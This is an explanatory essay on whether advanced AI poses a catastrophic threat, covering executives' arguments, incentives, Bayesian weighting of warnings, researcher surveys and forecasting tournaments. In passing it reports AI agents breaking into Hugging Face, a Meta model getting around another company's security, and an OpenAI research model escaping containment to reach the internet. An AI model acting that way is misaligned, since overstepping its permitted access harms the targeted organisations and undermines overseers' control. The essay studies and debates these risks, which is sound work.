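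Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke at the same session. His company was the victim in July, so he had more cause for complaint than anyone else there. But its business depends on people sharing models openly. In testimony to the US Congress in June 2023, he argued that openness spreads the gains from AI more widely and makes it safer, because outsiders can inspect it. A rule that suits Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights, could badly hurt Hugging Face.

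### The executives who reject the danger

Huang has been the most persistent critic. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) collects his statements. In July he said the idea that AI would end humanity was "complete nonsense". In September he told a G20 event that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and he compared AI to cars, which became safer as they developed. Later that month he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and that Altman and Amodei were irresponsible. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he would rather governments used existing laws than wrote new ones for AI.

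Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning AI researcher, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Asked about this estimate, Huang said that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist said it. He is right about that, and Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself calls such figures a "wild guess". But Huang has no more data to support zero than Hinton has to support 10 percent. Huang also argues that alarm itself does harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. That harm is real if the danger is imaginary, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is imaginary.

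The comparison with cars is better than it looks, because engineers learned from crashes and most safety rules came after deaths. This works as long as each accident is small enough to learn from, as AI's have been so far. Huang's opponents fear an accident that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake, so he would need to show that smaller failures will come first and give enough warning. The July break-ins could support him, since they were small failures that prompted a response.

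Huang does not dismiss safety. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which Amodei could agree with. At the end of September Nvidia released software and hardware that confine AI agents and stop any that stray, and one of its vice presidents said they could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Huang also says that the technology is "completely in our control" and that people who expect doom ought to stop working on it (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). If every worried engineer followed that advice, the people still building AI would be the ones least inclined to look for faults.

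Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2017 that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were pretty irresponsible. He reasoned that AI would prevent car accidents and help doctors diagnose disease, so anyone who argued against AI was arguing against those benefits. By July 2025 his view had partly changed. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* he wrote that superintelligence was in sight, that it would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He was more worried that a few companies would use it to automate all valuable work and leave everyone else on a dole. ABC News reports that in August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its own models had found ways around another company's security.

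Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of an investment firm that backs many AI start-ups, made the fullest case against the warnings in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that living things fight for survival because they evolved to, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He also asked what observation could prove the worried side wrong, and later that year he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths. The question about observations is the hardest of these points to answer, because a theory that fits every outcome is useless. His point about evolution is weaker, because the machine Altman described in 2015 could be dangerous without a survival instinct if people were in the way of its goal, and the claim that people will control AI assumes what is in dispute.

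ControlAI quotes Sundar Pichai of Google as saying in June 2025 that the underlying risk is "pretty high" but that he is optimistic, because all of humanity would work to prevent the danger if it became obvious. People can do that only if they believe the warnings in time.

### Marketing, or rules that shut out rivals

On the evening Amodei published his essay, David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", as Berkowitz reports. In November he had made the same charge against the legislation that Amodei later proposed. Regulatory capture strictly means that an industry has won over its regulator, but Sacks uses the term to mean that large companies ask for rules that they can afford and smaller ones can't.

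Safety rules can help large companies by driving out smaller competitors. Suppose a safety audit costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% and probably close. Andreessen's essay describes this with an old idea about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it gave them the market. On this view, sincere researchers are the Baptists and the company chiefs are the bootleggers.

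A simpler version of this criticism is that the warnings are advertising. A chief executive who says that his product might take over the internet is also telling investors how powerful it is. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares while talking of a market worth $30 trillion. Amodei's essay says that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which helps the critics' case, because the leaders would stay ahead if they all slowed down together.

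One reply is that some of the warnings came before the companies. Altman published his post ten months before OpenAI was founded, and in its second part he asked governments to regulate the technology, when he had no AI laboratory to protect. Amodei spoke in 2017, years before Anthropic existed. This rules out the idea that they invented the danger to sell products they already had, but it doesn't show that they had no interest at all. The warning was already a reason to start a company by May 2015, three months after the post, when Altman emailed Musk to suggest that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it had better be someone other than Google.

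Many of the people who give the same warning have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for over 40 years, told AFP in February 2026 that it was a dereliction of duty for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Russell also says he believes that each of the main chief executives wants to disarm but can't do it alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would throw its chief out. If he is right, Sacks's dare is a poor test, because a sincere executive and a cynical one would both carry on. Sacks said in November 2023, in a quotation that ControlAI has kept, that AGI was "a potential successor species", so he once found the worry plausible.

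Warning that a product is dangerous is also an odd way to sell it. Firms with a dangerous product usually deny the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades about cigarettes and cancer. An executive who announces the danger invites lawsuits and new laws. But a warning could still help sell AI, because people take a model's power to do harm as a sign of its quality, which they never did with cigarettes.

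Leaders who dismiss the danger also have a financial interest in doing so. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, though Hong notes that more spending on security would also increase demand for chips. Huang needs the goodwill of Trump, who decides whether Nvidia may export its best chips. Regulation would impose compliance costs on the kind of start-ups Andreessen backs. If self-interest discredits Amodei's warning, it also discredits Huang's reassurance, and neither statement helps us judge the threat.

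### How far a warning should change your mind

A statement from someone with a stake in the matter can still be evidence. Under Bayes' rule, its strength depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, so it is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose also that an executive with something to gain has an 80 percent chance of warning you if the danger is real and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. You would then hear the warning in 80 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 360 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 440 worlds with a warning, 80 are dangerous, so hearing it should raise your estimate to about 18 percent.

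Few people would give up a valuable job to warn you, even if they were frightened, so we assume the chance is only 0.3 if the danger is real. Hardly anyone would do it for no reason, so we assume the chance is 0.05 if the danger isn't real. You would then get this warning in 30 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 45 of the 900 safe ones, which raises your belief that the danger is real to 40 percent. Such a warning is rarer, but it is stronger evidence because faking it would mean giving up a valuable job. The table also includes a chip seller, who has a 0.7 chance of dismissing the danger if it is real and a 0.9 chance if it isn't.

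| What you hear | Dangerous worlds (of 100) | Safe worlds (of 900) | New belief, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive with an interest warns | 80 | 360 | about 18% |
| Someone gives up a valuable job to warn | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| An executive with an interest dismisses it | 70 | 810 | about 8% |

A second executive's warning should raise your belief much less than the first did, because these executives have influenced each other. Musk and Altman both recommended the same book by Nick Bostrom and founded OpenAI together, Amodei worked there, and on 12 September Musk and Altman were responding to his essay. Once you have heard Amodei, you would expect the others to agree whether or not the danger is real. If the chance of the second warning is by then 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.85 when it isn't, your belief goes from 18 to 19 percent. An independent warning would take it to about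 31 percent, so one from somebody with different friends and different reading would count for more.

The 40 percent also needs care, because there have been several such departures in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying that the world was in peril from AI and a whole series of other crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its advertising plans, which are unrelated to extinction. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September fits the example much better. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) quotes his charge that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that a former Google DeepMind employee warned a few days later that AI could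 "kill all humans".

Laboratories employ many people, and newspapers report the one who leaves with a warning and ignore the thousands who stay. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff and each has a one in a thousand chance of resigning in alarm during the year even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one of them will do so is about 95 percent. A resignation is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from a particular person whose judgement you already had reason to respect than when you learn only that somebody has quit. People who resign also differ in how much they give up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Someone whose shares are already secure gives up less by leaving.

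Coxon said he had resigned partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it might wipe out humanity before 2030. This is an insider's report of what his colleagues believe, and it is evidence against the theory that they are pretending to be afraid. They could still be wrong, since people who choose to work on a technology may overestimate its power.

### What the companies have done

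A company's actions are harder to fake than its statements, and OpenAI has twice paused some of its work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and that such training now runs without a live internet connection. Leaving computers idle for eleven days costs a great deal of money, but a company whose model has just escaped containment has to fix the flaw whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI takes containment seriously. They are weaker evidence about its larger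 fears.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training, on its own if necessary, if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent if a pause achieves nothing when one company does it but a lot when they all do, which is roughly what Russell says. A less friendly reading is that Anthropic gave up a promise it could have kept by itself and replaced it with one that depends on its rivals and on governments.

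The embedded evaluators are an exception, because a company can admit them without its rivals' agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes outsiders with offices, access badges and company laptops, and says that Altman promised to follow Anthropic's example. Both companies have since begun putting this into practice. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from the nonprofit METR have such access, and that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations that let it remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is the best answer so far to Sacks's dare, although the evaluators have no power to stop a training run.

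On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". As The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cited the commitment it dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included Max Tegmark, who has warned about extinction for years, and Steven Pinker, who has long thought such fears overblown, while some others want AI development to speed up.

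People who disagree so widely about the danger can sign the same statement because it is about whether Anthropic does what it says. The statement therefore does not support the claim that the warnings are false, and many signatories think the danger is greater than Anthropic admits. It does weaken the idea that a company can be trusted to manage the risk if it describes it well. Karpf had reached the same view in September. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still wanted someone else to set the pace.

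## What surveys of AI researchers found

Company leaders have a financial interest in what people believe about AI. Most researchers have less at stake in any one company, and there are thousands of them, so a survey can ask a large group the same question. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known number in the debate, a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, comes from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group's lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results for 2022 and 2023 and compares them with 2016.

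Each round went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 the team wrote to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 answered, about 21 percent of those contacted. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and 738 answered, or 17 percent. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose address it could find. It received 2,778 answers from 18,459 working addresses, or 15 percent. The team offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work and sent several reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about extinction would have no special reason to take part.

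The survey software showed each person only a random selection of the questions, and on several topics it also chose at random between different wordings of the same question. Because this choice was random, the groups that saw different wordings should be alike in other respects, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

### What researchers said in 2023

Every respondent was asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the extremely bad outcome, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

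The median is the middle answer when you sort all the answers from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15 and 40 percent. The fifth answer is 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 81, so the mean is 9 percent. If the most worried researcher changes her answer from 40 to 94, the mean rises to 15 percent and the median stays at 5. The median therefore reflects the typical researcher's answer but doesn't show how worried the most worried ones are. Their answers do affect the mean, but so do high numbers that someone typed carelessly. It also helps to know how many people gave a high answer. Three of these nine gave at least 10 percent, and in the real survey 38 percent did.

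Each respondent also received one of three questions directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These questions did not require respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
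| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median was twice as high among people who got the wording in the third row, which asks about loss of control. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to picture. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

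Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Many of these optimists still saw danger, with 48 percent giving at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

Researchers did not simply grow more alarmed as AI improved. Their median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in all three rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median for extremely good outcomes had dropped earlier, from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022.

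The survey also asked researchers about a version of I. J. Good's argument about runaway improvement: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress might become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But when another question asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, the median answer was only 10 percent. For within thirty years, it was 60 percent.

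Sceptics can take some comfort from the 55 percent of respondents who said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. But a researcher can consistently believe that most of the public fears the wrong things and that there is a 5 percent chance of disaster.

### What they wanted done

The share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Only 167 people answered in 2016, so that figure has a sampling error of about plus or minus eight points, but the 21-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work that aims mainly to reduce AI's risks rather than to improve its abilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier to understand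 and studying long-term existential risks, so some of the 70 percent may want more reliable software without fearing extinction.

Researchers were split on how fast AI should progress. The survey asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In response, 35 percent chose slower progress, including 5 percent who chose much slower, 27 percent chose the current speed, and 39 percent chose faster progress, including 16 percent who chose much faster. There was no majority for a slowdown even though the question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removed the usual objection that a rival would pull ahead.

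The third result concerns a problem that Norbert Wiener raised in 1960 and Stuart Russell put into modern terms: with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this either a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This is the survey's least helpful finding for anyone who wants to plan now. Researchers may have thought the problem could wait. Or they may have thought, as Dario Amodei did at the time, that the models were still too weak to study usefully, in which case they might answer differently today.

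All these answers date from October 2023, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results, although Grace said in July 2025, replying to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that they should be out soon. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, a sign that opinion has moved. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 35 percent of 2023, because slowing the most capable models is a narrower proposal than slowing all AI, but a majority for the narrower proposal would have been surprising three years ago.

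### The UCL survey

A University College London (UCL) survey from June and July 2024 appears to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent).

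In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not", but that conclusion doesn't follow from the responses. Respondents to the UCL question named their biggest worry, while respondents to the AI Impacts question estimated how likely something is. Imagine a thousand researchers who all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and the chance of a flood of fake news at 90 percent. If you ask each of them for one worry, nearly all may say fake news, and you would find almost no concern about extinction despite the 5 percent chance they all give it.

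AI Impacts' own results support this reading. Its 2023 survey asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent of respondents calling it a substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked seventh. Both surveys thus found that researchers worry more about misinformation than about a machine takeover, so their results differ much less than their headlines suggest.

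The 3.4 percent also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team counted worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control separately, as "alignment and control", with 4.0 percent. "Disempowerment" was another category, with 1.0 percent, and its sample answer was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI grows more capable. Together the three come to at most 8.4 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is close to the figure for misinformation, though still a small minority. Karanam says that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. The malicious use category could therefore include both fears of a home-made plague and fears of forged invoices.

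The UCL survey is good evidence on priority, the fourth claim people make in calling AI a serious threat. If most researchers thought extinction should outrank every other problem with AI, far more than 3 or even 8 percent would have named it. The survey also confirms that researchers are mostly positive about the technology. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent saw about as many of each, and 9 percent saw more risks. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were about five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5 percent of them did.

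O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on the risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey can't show whether that is right, because it measured what comes to researchers' minds first, and a sensible government also prepares for some risks that researchers think of later.

### A third wording, and different people

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at conferences on computers and language. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed.

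This statement should be easier to agree with than one about extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Still, a researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent may tick "disagree" because 5 percent sounds to him like "probably not". In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The two results would fit together well if the language researchers called something plausible only when they put its chance somewhat above 10 percent. The statement also covers only decisions made by AI this century, which leaves out later harm and people who use AI to do harm. Only 327 of 6,323 language researchers (about 5 percent) took part, so the difference could also come from who answered.

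A newspaper could truthfully report that 3, 36 or 58 percent of AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, so such a number is useful only to readers who know what question was asked. The 58 percent figure, for example, is the share of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

The results also depend on who is surveyed. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups and got 170 answers. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 percent in the largest group, which had attended conferences on AGI, and 8 percent among those from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. People who go to a conference on AGI presumably think AGI is important, for good or ill.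 AI Impacts avoided this problem by writing to everyone it could reach from mainstream conferences, and its mean of 9 percent in 2023 is close to that of the most-cited authors.

Even similar groups of researchers can give different estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which another team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question. Of the 2,652 people the team contacted, 524 answered, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent.

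### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

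He is right that the answer to such a question is a conditional forecast, and newspapers tend to drop the condition. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that HLMI will ever arrive, and a 5 percent chance that it ends in disaster if it does, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 2.5 percent. But the condition can't be what produced the 5 percent, because the three direct questions didn't include it and their medians were just as high or higher.

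Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited people to speculate about extinction without saying how it would happen. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that half of the respondents got questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before anything mentioned extinction. That answers the charge that the survey put people in a gloomy mood, but not van Erven's objection. The median answer was 5 percent when the question named no cause and 10 percent when it named loss of control. He was right that specifying a cause matters, but the higher number for the more specific question counts against his complaint that vagueness exaggerates the danger.

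Grace concedes a different weakness, which is that the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. She suspects that many respondents were thinking mainly of disempowerment, because some wrote about outcomes other than extinction in their comments. Saying that researchers see a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity therefore misquotes the survey.

Critics also question the funding of AI Impacts. Scientific American reports that it has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. Her team has published the questions and the anonymised answers, so sceptics can examine them. The 2019 survey is a more useful check because a different team ran it, and its lower median leaves some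 room for the critics' suspicion.

### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey. If they are less worried than those who did, the published figures are too high.

Of every 100 researchers the team contacted, 15 answered, and about 9 of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. For the median of all 100 to be 5 percent or more, at least 50 must give that answer, so 41 of the 85 who didn't answer would have to. That is 48 percent of them, compared with 58 percent of those who did answer. The nonrespondents would therefore have to be only moderately less worried for the true median to fall below 5 percent, perhaps to 3 or 4, but far less worried for it to be near zero.

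The evidence suggests that worried researchers were not especially keen to take part. If they had been, respondents who had hardly ever thought about the subject should have given lower numbers. But in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that people who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought also had a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions. Only about 10 percent of respondents had a particular interest in the subject. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few could have quit because they objected to it.

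Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that other busy senior people would do the same and leave the survey to their juniors. Grace and colleagues found that she was partly right. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to answer as the average. This made little difference to the result, because 59 percent of those who did answer gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The figure was 48 percent among people with twenty or more years in their field, so more experienced researchers may be slightly less worried. Mitchell also complained that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics. That is a fair point about whose views the survey represents,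 and nobody knows how those researchers would have answered.

The same problem is worse in the UCL survey. It reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started. The analysed answers come from about 4 percent of the people invited, and participants received no payment.

More than 1,500 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Even if everyone who didn't respond to the survey would have answered zero, it would still be false that only a few eccentrics in the field take the danger seriously.

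### Unstable answers

The survey's own results are the strongest evidence against it. As well as asking about HLMI, it asked some people when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and they say they don't know why. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how much a job involves.

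The question format also affects the forecast. Respondents put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for the probability. The published date combines the two.

The dates can double depending on the question's format, and the 5 percent may be unstable too. In a separate study, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about extinction from AI. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers as "1 in" some number, the estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI researchers may likewise write "5 percent" when they mean something tiny. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels limited to whole numbers, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had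 thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher numbers, although practice should correct such a mistake. These are good replies, but nobody has settled the matter by asking AI researchers the question with the lightning example and the "1 in" format.

### Researchers are not forecasters

One of the survey's forecasts has already proved wrong. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The researchers badly underestimated the technology in this case, but we can't infer from this whether they also underestimated the danger.

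Grace accepts that the respondents are unreliable forecasters but thinks their guesses are still worth having, because people used to say that nobody working on AI was worried, and because every AI policy rests on someone's guess about the future anyway. She wants people to treat the numbers as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis. Dietterich, who refused to give her a number, told Scientific American that the way to get useful answers is to fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Other teams have since tried an approach between the two, having trained forecasters and AI specialists answer the same questions and argue over their reasons.

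## What forecasting and risk panels found

AI Impacts questioned the researchers in each of its surveys only once. When two surveys a year apart give different results, the difference may only mean that different people answered. The organisers of a forecasting panel choose its members, ask for written reasons, and question the same people again after they have read one another's arguments or watched AI develop for some months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that following the same people may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

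Some panels also include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, as a check on the AI specialists.

### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. They made their own forecasts, refined them in teams, and wrote down the arguments on each side. The institute offered them money for persuading others.

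The institute couldn't pay participants for accurate forecasts about the year 2100, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored higher. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts below from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

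| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century. Yet when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they may have seen AI as underfunded, since the superforecasters still put nuclear risk first when they imagined dividing $50 billion from scratch.

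People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters scored higher because they predicted other superforecasters well, and they are a small community whose members talk to one another a lot. Their higher scores therefore may not mean that they are better at long-range forecasting.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument neither side had materially moved the other, which would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suspect that people looked for evidence that suited them, because the outcomes were too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass anyone. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The pattern of forecasts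 is weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects the danger to come late would forecast the same way.

Participants had simpler explanations. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to the task. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup.

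### Why more argument did not help

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and much more discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

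Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, and they expected the answer to one of the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Both groups also gave close to a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

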